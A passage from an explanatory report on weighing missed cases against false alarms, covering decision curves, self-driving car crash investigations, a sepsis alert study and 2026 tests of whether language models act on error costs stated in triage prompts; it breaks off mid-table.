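If experts can say roughly how likely each value of x is, the team can weight the curve by those likelihoods and average it to get a single expected cost. Giving every value equal weight can be misleading. Drummond and Holte quote Adams and Hand's objection that an average over all ratios is worthless for choosing between the two models if the true ratio certainly lies on one side of the crossing point.

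### Net benefit and decision curves

Medical researchers use a similar tool, which Vickers and Elkin introduced in *Decision curve analysis* (2006). They start from the risk t at which a patient would choose treatment, and infer the cost ratio from it. The net benefit of a model on n patients is

(true positives / n) − (false positives / n) × t / (1 − t).

At a threshold of 10 percent, each false positive cancels a ninth of a true positive.

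In an example from Vickers and colleagues, 10 percent of men with a raised result on a blood test have high-grade prostate cancer. A second test detects 40 percent of these cancers and wrongly flags 10 percent of the other men. Among 100 men, it finds 4 cancers and leads to 9 needless biopsies. At a threshold of 10 percent, its net benefit is 0.04 − 0.09 / 9 = 0.03, which is as good as finding 3 cancers with no needless biopsies. The same calculation at other thresholds gives:

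| Threshold | Cost ratio | Net benefit of the test | Net benefit of a biopsy for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 | 0.035 | 0.053 |
| 10% | 9 | 0.030 | 0 |
| 20% | 4 | 0.018 | −0.125 |

A decision curve plots net benefit against the threshold. The curves for these two options cross at about 7 percent, so a doctor who would order a biopsy at a 5 percent risk should skip the test and order a biopsy for everybody. Vickers and colleagues also plot a statistical model that has the highest net benefit at every threshold from about 3 percent to 20 percent. They think no patient or doctor could reasonably want to wait when the risk is above 20 percent. Doctors with cost ratios from 4 to about 32 can therefore agree to use this model, though each needs their own threshold.

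*Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models* (Millard, Sperrin and colleagues, 2025) proves that decision curves and Brier curves, a type of cost curve, always favour the same model at any one threshold. They can disagree when someone combines results from several thresholds, because they scale costs differently. Decision curves plot net benefit, which fixes the cost of a missed case at 1, while Brier curves fix the sum of the costs of a missed case and a false positive at 2. As the threshold rises from 5 to 20 percent, the cost of a missed case therefore stays at 1 in net benefit but falls from 1.9 to 1.6 in the Brier curve.

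Neither assumption has to be true. In prostate screening, younger men have lower thresholds partly because they stand to lose more years of life if doctors miss a cancer. A clinic that wants one overall score for patients of all ages needs the actual costs for each age group, since the ratios alone don't determine how much each group's errors should count.

### Uncertain frequencies

Flores and colleagues propose a score for developers who know the cost ratio but not how common the positive cases will be. The developers choose a lowest and a highest plausible frequency, a and b, and average the net benefit between them:

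1 / (ℓ(b) − ℓ(a)) × ∫ NB(π) dℓ(π), from π = a to π = b, where ℓ(π) = ln(π / (1 − π)).

Averaging over the log-odds gives equal weight to equal multiples of the odds. For example, if the range is 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100, about half the weight falls below 1 in 1,000. At each frequency, the calculation first corrects the model's probabilities with Bayes' rule.

Flores and colleagues prove that this average is equivalent to a log loss with clipped scores, which ignores differences among scores below a certain range and among scores above it. Suppose children were 1 percent of the shapes in the car's training data and could be anywhere from 0.1 to 4 percent on the road. With a threshold of 0.01, the frequency of children could change the car's action only when the original score was between about 0.002 and 0.09.

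The method keeps the cost ratio fixed. Averaging over the ratio as well produces formulas that Flores and colleagues consider too opaque and too slow to compute for practical use. A team that is unsure of both could calculate the score at ratios of 20, 99 and 400 and check whether the same model scores best each time.

### Putting numbers on people and roads

None of these methods determines what the ratio should be. *The Ethical Dilemma when (not) Setting up Cost-based Decision Rules* (Chan, Rottmann and colleagues, 2019) discusses this problem for semantic segmentation, in which a network labels every pixel of a street scene as road, person, building and so on. A developer who keeps the default rule of picking the most likely class treats mistaking a person for the road as no worse than mistaking a building for a tree. A common alternative divides each class's probability by the class's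 frequency, but this also implies costs, based on how rare each class is.

Chan and colleagues applied three cost matrices to the output of one trained network. An "altruistic" matrix gives priority to people and other road users, an "egoistic" one to the car's passenger, and the default treats all errors as equal. The first two contain costs from 1 to 1,000, which Chan and colleagues chose only for illustration. For the part of the image showing the street ahead, the results were:

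| Cost matrix | Person pixels found | "Person" labels that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Altruistic | 99.8% | 41.1% |
| Equal costs | 95.0% | 89.9% |
| Egoistic | 70.1% | 93.9% |

For every 1,000 pixels that show a person, the model finds about 48 more with the altruistic matrix than with the default, and wrongly labels about 1,320 more pixels as "person". Choosing between the matrices means deciding whether missing one pixel of a person is worse than wrongly labeling about 27 others. Most of the missed pixels belonged to people who were partly hidden, so the default didn't miss 5 percent of the people.

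Ethical theories don't determine the exact costs. A German government commission on automated driving put the protection of individuals above all utilitarian considerations. Chan and colleagues note that a strict reading would never allow a car to mistake a human for something else. In the threshold formula, that makes the cost of a miss infinite and the threshold zero, so the car would brake for everything. A consequentialist would compare results like those in the table, but would still have to weigh missed people against false alarms. Opinion polls could be used to set the costs, but answers to similar questions differ strongly between cultures.

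A decision can imply a ratio between the harms of two errors even when the person making it would prefer not to put a number on a life. *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests* explains that a treatment threshold of 5 percent implies that leaving the disease untreated is 19 times as bad as treating someone needlessly, whether or not the doctor thinks of it that way. A language model's choices can imply a ratio in the same way.

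But an explicit number can look more precise than it is. *Decision curve analysis apropos of choice of preferable treatment positioning*, a study of breast cancer radiotherapy, says that the profit from a correct decision and the loss from a wrong one are unknown in most applications and impossible to measure. *Decision curve analysis revisited* calls their ratio subjective. Once a 99 is in the software, it looks as reliable as a measured braking distance, and engineers may copy it into the next vehicle without asking where it came from. This risk is greater when the number is hidden in an old training run than when it is in a decision rule that people can inspect.

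Stating a range avoids much of the false precision. For the 10,000 shapes, every ratio between 49 and 499 leads to the same actions, so people who favour 99 and people who favour 400 don't need to settle their disagreement. Provost and Fawcett give an example with five negatives for every positive, in which a false alarm costs $10 to $20 and a miss costs $200 to $250. One classifier is best throughout that range, and only its threshold needs adjusting. If the range is instead equivalent to ratios from about 1.7 to 10, with the same mix of negatives and positives, three different classifiers are each best for part of it. The team then has to narrow the range before it can choose, perhaps by asking people which of two outcomes is worse rather than for a number.

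## What perception failures in service show

Accident investigators can trace a single perception error from the sensor to the brakes, which training experiments rarely do. Abrecht and colleagues describe that path in the terms of ISO 21448, an international standard for hazards that arise without any component breaking. A triggering condition, such as an unfamiliar road sign, exposes a weakness in the network and leads it to give a wrong output, which may or may not lead to dangerous driving. For example, no harm follows if the network mistakes a new kind of stop sign for another sign that also requires stopping.

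The two best-documented accidents between automated cars and pedestrians fit this description. Investigators found no failed sensor in either car.

### Tempe, 2018

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car operated by Uber's self-driving division killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates transport accidents in the United States. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds from the car's logs:

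| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
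| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The software never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian. According to the NTSB, its designers had not provided for people who cross away from a crosswalk. The wrong labels did harm mainly by disrupting the software's predictions of where she would go. To predict an object's path, the software combined its earlier positions with a typical goal for its class, such as following the lane. Whenever the class changed, the software discarded the earlier positions. For more than four seconds, as Herzberg walked towards the car's lane, the software alternated between predicting that she would stay still and predicting that she would travel along the next lane.

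The deceleration needed to stop before reaching her increased sharply over those seconds. The braking formula from Kaul and colleagues, with a delay of 0.3 seconds, puts it at about 2.9 metres per second squared at 3.9 seconds, when the car was 74 metres away. It was about 4.5 at 2.6 seconds and about 11 at 1.2 seconds, which was more than the car could achieve on that road.

The software did not detect an emergency until 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber defined an emergency as a situation that called for braking harder than 7 metres per second squared or for a very abrupt change in braking. The software then suppressed braking for one second, during which it was supposed to verify the hazard and look for another path, or the human operator was supposed to take over. Uber told the NTSB that it had added this delay, called "action suppression", because false alarms could set off extreme manoeuvres.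 The operator got no alert when the delay began. By the time it ended, the permitted braking could no longer prevent a collision. In that situation, the system was designed to sound a warning and slow the car gradually, without braking hard to soften the impact. The car was travelling at 39 mph when it hit her.

The delay probably did less harm than the lost tracking history. If the brakes had applied the full 7 metres per second squared immediately at 1.2 seconds, the car would have hit her at roughly 17 mph. But Uber also limited how quickly the braking force could build up, so the car would still have hit her at between 30 and 35 mph even if the brakes had responded immediately.

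Volvo, the car's manufacturer, had fitted its own emergency braking system, which Uber's software switched off whenever the car was driving itself. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's walk. Its system would have started braking 1.4 seconds before the impact and avoided her in 17 of the 20, because slowing the car would have given her time to get past. In the other three, the car would have hit her at less than 10 mph. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, so it overstates what the system could have done at night.

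Action suppression was a decision rule that implicitly weighted misses against false alarms. If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, and the delay turns every real emergency into a collision, waiting makes sense only when fewer than 1 in 100 detected emergencies are real. Uber could justify waiting when a larger share were real if the operator reliably took over, and it had weighted misses as if an attentive operator would usually prevent the harm. But the operator was looking down at her phone, as she had been for 34 percent of the time that the car was moving on public roads. The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause and Uber's inadequate safety culture as a contributing factor.

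This case best supports a decision layer that uses probabilities. Suppose the network had given Herzberg a 0.41 probability of being a vehicle, 0.39 of being a bicycle and 0.20 of being a pedestrian. A small change in the image would switch the top label and erase her history, while the pedestrian probability stayed far above any sensible threshold. But the NTSB's table lists only labels, not probabilities. No threshold would have helped if the network gave "pedestrian" a probability near zero because its training data contained nobody like her.

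Weighted training might have helped too. If extra weight on pedestrians had produced a steady "pedestrian" label, the software would have kept Herzberg's earlier positions and could have predicted that she would cross. Training against the planner might have taught the network to avoid switching labels, but that would only have worked around a defect that Uber could repair directly. After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's history when its class changes, and to brake hard even when it can't avoid a collision. Fortune (2019) reported that Uber told the NTSB the new software would have identified Herzberg correctly and begun braking more than four seconds before the impact. Uber had made many changes by then, so this result doesn't show which of them mattered.

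### San Francisco, 2023

On 2 October 2023, a Nissan with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her in front of a driverless taxi in the next lane. The taxi, operated by the General Motors subsidiary Cruise, ran her over, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. Cruise (2024) published an investigation by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, with a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent.

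The taxi had tracked the woman correctly for more than half a minute. The paths it predicted for her and the Nissan were consistent with a collision, but its software checked only for conflicts with the taxi's own path. The Nissan hit her 2.9 seconds before the taxi did, and within a second of that first impact the taxi was tracking her only intermittently. She landed in the taxi's lane 0.78 seconds before it hit her. It sent its first braking command 0.25 seconds before impact and hit her at 18.6 mph.

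Investigators disagree about whether the taxi could have stopped in time. Exponent concluded that it might not have avoided her even if it had reacted to the first collision, and that a reasonable human driver probably couldn't have. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, points to Exponent's own calculation that a braking command at 0.78 seconds would have prevented any contact. She landed at that moment, so a taxi that braked only after detecting her in its lane would have had to react instantly. One that slowed down when the Nissan hit her would have had two more seconds. Koopman's criticism therefore applies most strongly to the taxi's predictions.

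The second error came after the impact. The taxi used tracking data from just before the collision to work out where it had been hit. Only the woman's raised leg was in view of the lidar sensors (which measure distance with laser light), and the software wrongly placed her at the taxi's side. The taxi would have made an emergency stop and stayed there after a frontal collision with a person, but after a side collision it was supposed to move to the outermost lane. It was already in that lane, but its map marked the lane's edge in the wrong place. The taxi started moving again 0.05 seconds after it had stopped, and reached 7.7 mph. It stopped only because the software detected the unusual wheel movement caused by her body resisting the wheels.

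As a precaution, Cruise's software treated every object other than a vehicle as a vulnerable road user after any collision, even if it couldn't classify the object. Exponent therefore found that the intermittent classification made no difference to what the taxi did next. The error that mattered was about position, and a higher training weight on the pedestrian class wouldn't directly address it. A loss that penalises dangerous errors of position, like the one Liao and colleagues used, would address it more directly, but they designed theirs for objects ahead of a moving car, and the woman was under the taxi.

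A decision rule could have allowed for the uncertainty. Suppose staying in the lane does a harm of 1, by blocking traffic, and moving with a person underneath does a harm of 1,000. The taxi should then move only if the chance that someone is underneath is below 0.001. It had just hit something it treated as a person and had lost track of that person's position, so a calibrated estimate would very probably have been higher. Cruise's software instead chose its response from a single classification of which side the impact was on.

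The taxi could also have waited for help. Koopman argues that it should have needed permission from Cruise's remote staff before moving again. The staff connected to the taxi within five seconds of the impact and had video of the woman on its hood. A delay of a few seconds would have been minor compared with the risk of dragging her.

Cruise recalled the software in November 2023. The recall covered 950 units, according to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* on the defect, Cruise wrote that the software could make a car pull over when it should have stayed where it was. Cruise located the defect in the collision detection subsystem, which connects perception to the choice of manoeuvre.

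### Braking for nothing

Ten months before that accident, NHTSA had begun investigating the same company's cars for braking too hard. After October 2023 it was also investigating whether they were careful enough around pedestrians. According to NHTSA, that investigation followed two crash reports and two public reports of cars encroaching on people in crosswalks. A single fleet can therefore make both errors, and moving one threshold up or down would reduce one error but increase the other.

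The braking investigation led to another recall in August 2024. According to a summary of the recall, *Software may cause unexpected braking* (2024), the 1,194 recalled vehicles could brake unexpectedly when a vehicle or cyclist approached from behind. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* on the defect describes the danger as a rear-end collision with anyone following closely.

The harm from a false alarm therefore depends on who is behind the car. If a cyclist is following so closely that a needless stop has a loss of 10 instead of 1, the threshold for braking rises from 0.01 to 10 / (10 + 99), or about 0.09. A 0.03 chance that the shape is a child would then no longer justify a full stop, though it might justify slowing down. Advocates of training against the controller are right that the harm depends on the situation, but a decision rule can also take the cyclist into account if the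 car's rear sensors detect one.

According to Uber's records, its test cars were involved in 37 crashes and incidents while driving themselves between September 2016 and the Tempe crash. In 25 of these, another vehicle hit the test car from behind. The NTSB doesn't say how many of the 25 followed unnecessary braking, and some of the test cars were probably waiting at red lights.

Needless braking also affects cars that people drive themselves. In February 2022 NHTSA opened an investigation into about 416,000 Tesla Model 3 and Model Y cars after 354 owners complained within nine months that their cars had braked suddenly for no apparent reason while a driver-assistance system was on. Complaints don't give a reliable rate of needless braking, because many drivers never report it and some braking that seems needless has a cause the driver missed.

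A Tesla recall in late 2021 had a clearer cause, a software update that disrupted communication between two computer chips in 11,704 cars. The networks that processed video then ran less consistently and produced false readings of other vehicles' speeds, which could trigger emergency braking. Retraining the networks with different error weights would have been the wrong repair, because they were getting computing time irregularly.

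### Poles, chains and gates

In May 2024 an empty driverless Waymo taxi hit a wooden utility pole in a Phoenix alley at about 8 mph. Waymo recalled the software in 672 vehicles the next month. It said the software had given the pole a low "damage score" and the map lacked a hard edge between the pole and the road. Waymo corrected both problems.

A damage score estimates how harmful it would be to hit an object, so the error here was in the estimated harm, not in the estimated probability that something was there. Suppose the software is 95 percent sure of a pole but gives it a damage score of 0.01, as if it were a clump of weeds. The expected damage from driving on is then 0.0095, and almost any detour looks worse. Even a perfectly calibrated detector can't prevent this. The case supports keeping damage scores where engineers can find and correct them, but also shows that a decision layer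 can contain mistakes as dangerous as those in a network.

In May 2025 Waymo issued another recall, for 1,212 vehicles whose earlier software could let them hit chains, gates and similar barriers. NHTSA had been investigating collisions, none of which caused injuries, with objects that a competent driver would be expected to avoid. A vehicle might hit a thin chain across a road because its software failed to detect the chain, which is hard to do, or because it detected the chain but treated it as harmless. The first problem calls for better perception and the second for a different weighting of errors, so the collisions alone don't show which of the three approaches is best.

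### A standard that tests both errors

The US standard for automatic emergency braking, FMVSS 127, which NHTSA adopted in May 2024, sets requirements for missed and false activations. According to *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026), new cars and light trucks must avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at speeds up to 62 mph, detect pedestrians in daylight and darkness, and brake automatically at speeds up to 90 mph for vehicles and 45 mph for pedestrians. NHTSA estimates the standard would prevent at least 360 deaths and over 24,000 injuries a year.

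The tests for false activation are much narrower. In one, the car drives over a steel plate of the kind that covers roadworks, and in the other it passes between two parked cars, both at 50 mph. The system must not add more than 0.25 g of braking in either test, which is about a quarter of the hardest braking possible on a dry road.

A car can pass both tests and still brake needlessly too often. If a system brakes for one steel plate in 1,000, it has a 99.9 percent chance of passing a single run. But if a million such cars each cross one plate a day, they will brake needlessly 1,000 times a day. The tests also omit other causes of needless braking, such as shadows, bridges and plastic bags.

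The standard limits each kind of error separately instead of stating a cost ratio. This is somewhat like Neyman–Pearson classification, although a few runs on a track can't establish an error rate. The standard tests the whole vehicle, so a manufacturer can pass by weighting the training loss, choosing a threshold or training the detector for its effect on braking. Compliance therefore provides no evidence about which method is best.

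Manufacturers asked NHTSA to reconsider the rule. In November 2024, the Federal Register's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024) corrected the test in which a pedestrian steps out from behind an obstruction, clarified the warning signals and denied most other requests. The industry's main trade group said the standard would "endlessly – and unnecessarily – frustrate drivers" and went to court in January 2025. The court put the case on hold the following month, and it was still on hold in April 2026.

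On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the automatic emergency braking deadline for major manufacturers from September 2029 to September 2031. The public can still comment, and the 2029 date remains in force until the agency adopts the change, although the headline of its announcement, *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, makes the extension sound final. In preliminary tests on 2025 models, current systems had trouble avoiding contact consistently at high speed and in low light. The agency is also asking for data on false-positive braking and the dangers of unexpected stops. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, called the delay unnecessary in a statement reproduced in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026).

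The requested data could show whether any threshold lets a system pass the collision tests with an acceptable number of needless stops. If one does, manufacturers only have to find it. If none does, they need better sensors or a model that separates pedestrians from shadows more reliably at night.

### The price of false alarms in a hospital

False alarms are easier to count in hospitals, because researchers can follow every patient, including those who triggered no alarm. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021), Wong, Otles and colleagues tested software that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Epic, a large supplier of medical records systems, had sold it to hundreds of hospitals. The study covered 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, and patients developed sepsis in 2,552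 of them.

With the alert threshold set at a score of 6, which is within the range Epic recommended, the software raised an alert in 6,971 stays, or 18 percent. Only 843 of these stays involved sepsis. The software missed the other 1,709 sepsis cases, 67 percent of the total. Its AUROC was 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported.

There were about seven false alerts for each true one. Compared with doing nothing, the software could be worthwhile if a missed case of sepsis were more than seven times as bad as a needless examination. But the hospital's alternative was its own doctors, who had already recognised many of the 843 cases. In only 183 had the patient not received timely antibiotics. If alerts about the others did no good, the hospital got about 37 unhelpful alerts for each helpful one, and a missed case would have to be more than 37 times as bad as a needless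 examination to justify the alerts.

A false alarm can also do more harm as the number of alarms rises. A nurse who gets one needless alert loses a few minutes, but one who gets 20 may start to dismiss real alerts. A cost matrix with a fixed entry for false positives doesn't include that effect.

Hospitals that bought the software couldn't retrain it, so they could easily adjust only the threshold. Supporters of a separate decision rule have this situation in mind, but at an AUROC of 0.63, changing the threshold would mostly trade missed cases for false alerts. The study didn't include a version trained with different weights, so it can't show whether weighting would have improved the ranking.

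### What accidents can't prove

Unlike the sepsis study, which counted both successes and failures, an accident report is written only after a failure. Uber's cars had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times before the crash, and the NTSB's report doesn't include how many dangerous false alarms action suppression prevented on those trips. An investigation of one death can't provide that number, but any judgement of the rule depends on it. Action suppression was a bad rule if it prevented none, but it is harder to judge if it prevented ten serious rear-end collisions.

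A single accident also gives only a rough idea of the risk. Cruise described the San Francisco accident as its first pedestrian injury in over five million miles. Based on that record, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from one injury per 900,000 miles to one per 200 million miles.

Hindsight makes some repairs look better than they are. Anyone who knows that Herzberg was crossing the road can pick a threshold that would have stopped the car, but the same threshold might also have stopped it for hundreds of signs and bushes on the way there. The reports on Tempe and San Francisco show that lost tracking history and a mistaken impact location contributed to the harm, which is good evidence for repairing the link between perception and planning. But they contain no comparison between a weighted network and an unweighted one, or between a detector trained against its planner and one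 trained for accuracy.

Developers could make that comparison by running each version of the software on the same recordings, which their cars already collect, of accidents, near misses and thousands of hours of uneventful driving. They could then count the missed dangers and needless stops. Once a version brakes at a different moment from the original car, the recording no longer shows what would have happened next, so developers have to simulate it.

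## Do language models act on the error costs they are told?

A hospital that buys a sepsis alarm can adjust its threshold but can't retrain it. With a general-purpose language model, the hospital can also state the error costs in the prompt, for example by writing that a missed emergency is ten times as bad as an unnecessary visit. The prompt then serves as a decision layer, provided the model's answers change as the costs require. In 2026, several groups tested whether they do, mostly on medical decisions such as triage (deciding how urgently a patient needs care).

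### The emergencies that ChatGPT Health missed

In January 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a consumer service that advises people how soon to see a doctor. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, tested it on 60 written cases. Each case had 16 versions, which varied details such as the patient's race and whether friends or family had played down the symptoms. The service had to recommend monitoring at home, seeing a doctor within weeks, seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, or going to the emergency department immediately.

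In the half of the cases that had a single correct answer, the service gave the right advice to 93 percent of the semi-urgent patients but only 48 percent of the emergency patients. It told 33 of the 64 emergency patients to see a doctor in the next day or two. It also recommended too much care for 83 of the 128 patients who could have stayed at home, though it sent none of them to the emergency department.

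The 64 emergencies were versions of only four cases, each involving either an asthma attack or diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood). Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. The service made no such errors in 128 further responses about textbook emergencies such as strokes. The 52 percent is therefore a poor estimate of how often it misses emergencies in general.

How often models recommend too little care also depends on the form of the answer. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, gave one version of each of the four emergency cases to six other models. With the original prompt, the models recommended too little care in 17 percent of responses. When the same facts were written in a patient's own style, they did so in 50 percent of responses if they answered in prose and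 21 percent if they answered with a single letter.

All the prose answers counted as errors fell into the "24 to 48 hours" category, but many of them advised same-day care and told the patient to go to the emergency department if, for example, a glucose reading was high. Fraile Navarro and colleagues collected new responses for each format, so they can't separate changes in the advice from changes in the scoring. The physician who audited a sample of the answers also disagreed that the asthma patient clearly needed the emergency department.

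Models also differ in how often they recommend too little care. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, a 2026 test on respiratory questions, ChatGPT-5.5 did so in 4 of 50 high-risk responses, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 8 and Grok 4.1 in 11.

### Separating the probability from the decision

A miss rate can't show whether a model failed to recognise an emergency or recognised it but gave too little weight to the consequences of missing it. In one asthma response, ChatGPT Health described a raised carbon dioxide level as an early sign of poor breathing but didn't recommend emergency care.

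Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, reused Ramaswamy and colleagues' cases to measure models' probability estimates separately from their decisions. For each patient, they asked in one conversation for the probability that the patient needed emergency care now, without mentioning costs. In another, they asked for a yes-or-no decision about going to the emergency department. They tested two models from each of three families: GPT-5.4 and the smaller GPT-5-mini, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5, and the Pro and Flash versions of DeepSeek V4. They ran each model at three levels of reasoning (the working a model does before it answers), for a total of 18 configurations.

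The decision prompt had eight versions, one of which included no costs. The other seven included the cost of a missed emergency relative to that of an unnecessary visit, at ratios from 1:100 to 100:1, and an instruction to choose the decision with the lowest expected cost.

A model's decisions and probabilities together imply a cost ratio. If it refers every patient to whom it gives a probability above 0.2, and no one else, its threshold is 0.2 and its ratio is 0.8 / 0.2 = 4. Real decisions are less tidy, so Yamin and colleagues fitted a statistical model from economics that allows for some randomness. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, had developed this approach two months earlier. With two actions, it assumes that

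ln [P(refer) / P(not refer)] = p × FN − (1 − p) × FP = (FN + FP) × p − FP,

where p is the model's stated probability. The fit finds the values of FN and FP that make the observed decisions most likely. Suppose the best fit is 10p − 2. Then FP is 2, FN is 8, the ratio is 4 and the threshold is 0.2. Such a model would refer 27 percent of patients at a probability of 0.1 and 73 percent at 0.3. Only the ratio is meaningful, because doubling both costs along with the amount of randomness would produce the same choices.

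This calculation doesn't need the correct diagnoses, so the triage study could use all 1,248 case versions, including 288 extra textbook ones. A single threshold on a model's own probabilities generally reproduced 80 to 100 percent of its decisions.

Asking a model for its cost ratio is much less reliable than inferring the ratio from its decisions. Yamin and colleagues compared the two methods on four model configurations in the earlier study, which covered four diagnostic tasks. The ratios that the models reported for a task predicted between 24 and 58 percent of their decisions, while the ratios inferred from their behaviour predicted between 61 and 82 percent.

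### Good rankings and unpredictable defaults

The main triage analysis compared 64 emergencies with 512 clear non-emergencies. Every configuration ranked the emergencies well above the non-emergencies, with an AUROC of 0.95 to 0.99. On the full set, which also counted borderline cases as emergencies, the models with high reasoning had an AUROC of 0.88 to 0.94. The main result has the same weakness as the 52 percent miss rate, since all 64 emergencies are cases of asthma or ketoacidosis. It is good evidence that the models can rank these cases above less urgent ones, but not that they can recognise emergencies in general.

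ChatGPT Health had caught 48 percent of the emergencies while sending about 10 percent of the other patients to the emergency department. The main comparison also included GPT-5.4, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Claude Fable 5. With no costs in the prompt, these models caught 94 to 100 percent of the emergencies, with false-alarm rates of 12 to 28 percent.

A model that caught 97 percent of the emergencies, with a false-alarm rate of 20 percent, would find 31 more of the 64 emergencies than ChatGPT Health did, but would also lead to 51 more unnecessary visits. That model would be the better choice for anyone who thinks a missed emergency is more than about 1.6 times as bad as an unnecessary visit.

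When the prompt gave no costs, the recovered ratios showed a moderate to strong preference for avoiding missed emergencies. They differed between models and between reasoning levels of the same model. A clinic that switched to a cheaper reasoning setting could therefore change its triage policy without noticing.

These cautious defaults seem to conflict with the results for ChatGPT Health, which reportedly ran on GPT-5-mini. This may be partly because a recovered ratio describes decisions relative to the model's own probabilities. If a model estimates a 0.1 probability of an emergency for a group of patients, and 40 percent of them are actually having one, it will still send them home at a ratio of 4.

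Yamin and colleagues caution that a badly placed threshold can't account for all of ChatGPT Health's errors, because the service caught fewer emergencies than GPT-5-mini's probabilities would have allowed at the same false-alarm rate. It may not have applied any single set of costs consistently. They couldn't test the service itself, because that version is no longer available and OpenAI hasn't disclosed its instructions or safeguards. GPT-5-mini is a substitute, though its decisions most closely matched the published ones. The comparison also sets a four-way choice against a yes-or-no question, and Fraile Navarro and colleagues' results suggest that this difference could matter.

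### Which models followed the stated costs

When told that a missed emergency was five or ten times as bad as an unnecessary visit, GPT-5-mini with reasoning caught roughly 50 percent more emergencies in a subset of the cases, without more unnecessary visits. Lowering the threshold for recommending a visit normally adds unnecessary ones, so stating the costs probably made the model's decisions more consistent with its probabilities, as well as more cautious. On the full set of cases, it caught roughly 30 percent more emergencies, with slightly more unnecessary visits.

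The models varied in how closely their recovered ratios matched the stated ones:

| Model | Response to the stated ratio |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Followed it closely, even with minimal reasoning |
| GPT-5-mini and both DeepSeek models, with reasoning | Followed it closely over most of the range |
| GPT-5-mini with minimal reasoning, and both DeepSeek models with none | Hardly changed, and stayed cautious whatever the ratio |
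| Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 | Moved in the right direction at every reasoning level, but not far enough |

The Claude models fell short most at extreme ratios, where a weak response does the most harm. If a clinic states a ratio of 100 but the model acts on a ratio of 20, the model's threshold is about 0.05 instead of 0.01, so it sends home every patient with a 3 percent risk.

Yamin and colleagues got similar results when they told the models the probability threshold directly, so calculating the threshold from the costs was probably not the main obstacle.

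The earlier study of diagnostic tasks found less reliable control. Stating the costs moved GPT-5's implied ratios in the wrong direction in 12.5 percent of settings with high reasoning and 25 percent with minimal reasoning. Supplying the true probability of disease made the models less willing to defer the decision, as though deferring had become more costly, although the prompt contained nothing new about costs. A prompt meant to correct the probabilities can therefore also change how a model weights errors.

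### Moving the threshold out of the prompt

A model that followed the stated ratio exactly could still make bad decisions if it was poorly calibrated, as most of the models in the triage study were. Yamin and colleagues suggest that clinicians review a sample of local cases and find the threshold with the lowest total cost for each model. This is the empirical thresholding described earlier, applied to a language model's scores, so it also needs enough emergencies among the reviewed cases.

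The clinic can apply this threshold outside the model or convert it back into a ratio for the prompt. If the best threshold were 0.04, the prompt would have to state a ratio of 24, even though the clinic's real ratio was 10. A later reader might mistake the 24 for the clinic's judgement, and a model that responds weakly to stated ratios still wouldn't act on it. Applying the threshold outside the model avoids both problems and lets the clinic change the ratio without rechecking how the model reacts to the new wording.

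### Four older models and a diabetes test

*Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (Liu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) reports much weaker responses to stated costs. The study tested four models from 2024 whose parameters anyone can download: Qwen-2.5 with 7 and 32 billion parameters, and Llama-3.1 with 8 and 70 billion. Each model read the records of 768 patients and classified each patient's diabetes risk in one word, HIGH or LOW. The prompts gave 11 cost ratios, from 1:20 to 20:1, in three wordings.

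Because the models are open, Liu and colleagues could also examine their activations, the numbers that a network computes at each layer. A simple linear probe on these numbers predicted which patients had diabetes with an AUROC of 0.81 to 0.83, about as well as conventional classifiers do. Another probe distinguished prompts that put the higher cost on missed cases from prompts that put it on false alarms. In the early layers, its success partly reflects the different wording of the two kinds of prompt, but it also worked in the layers where the model was forming its answer.

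A model may have this information without using it correctly, so Liu and colleagues ran two tests on the answers, based on the log-odds of HIGH over LOW, which they call z.

The mirror test makes each kind of error more costly in turn. Raising the cost of a missed case should push the answer towards HIGH, and raising the cost of a false alarm should push it towards LOW:

z(20:1) − z(2:1) > 0 and z(1:20) − z(1:2) < 0.

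A model passes for a given wording if most patients' answers move the right way on both sides. These are four of the 12 combinations of model and wording:

| Model and wording | Average change when misses cost more | Average change when false alarms cost more | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
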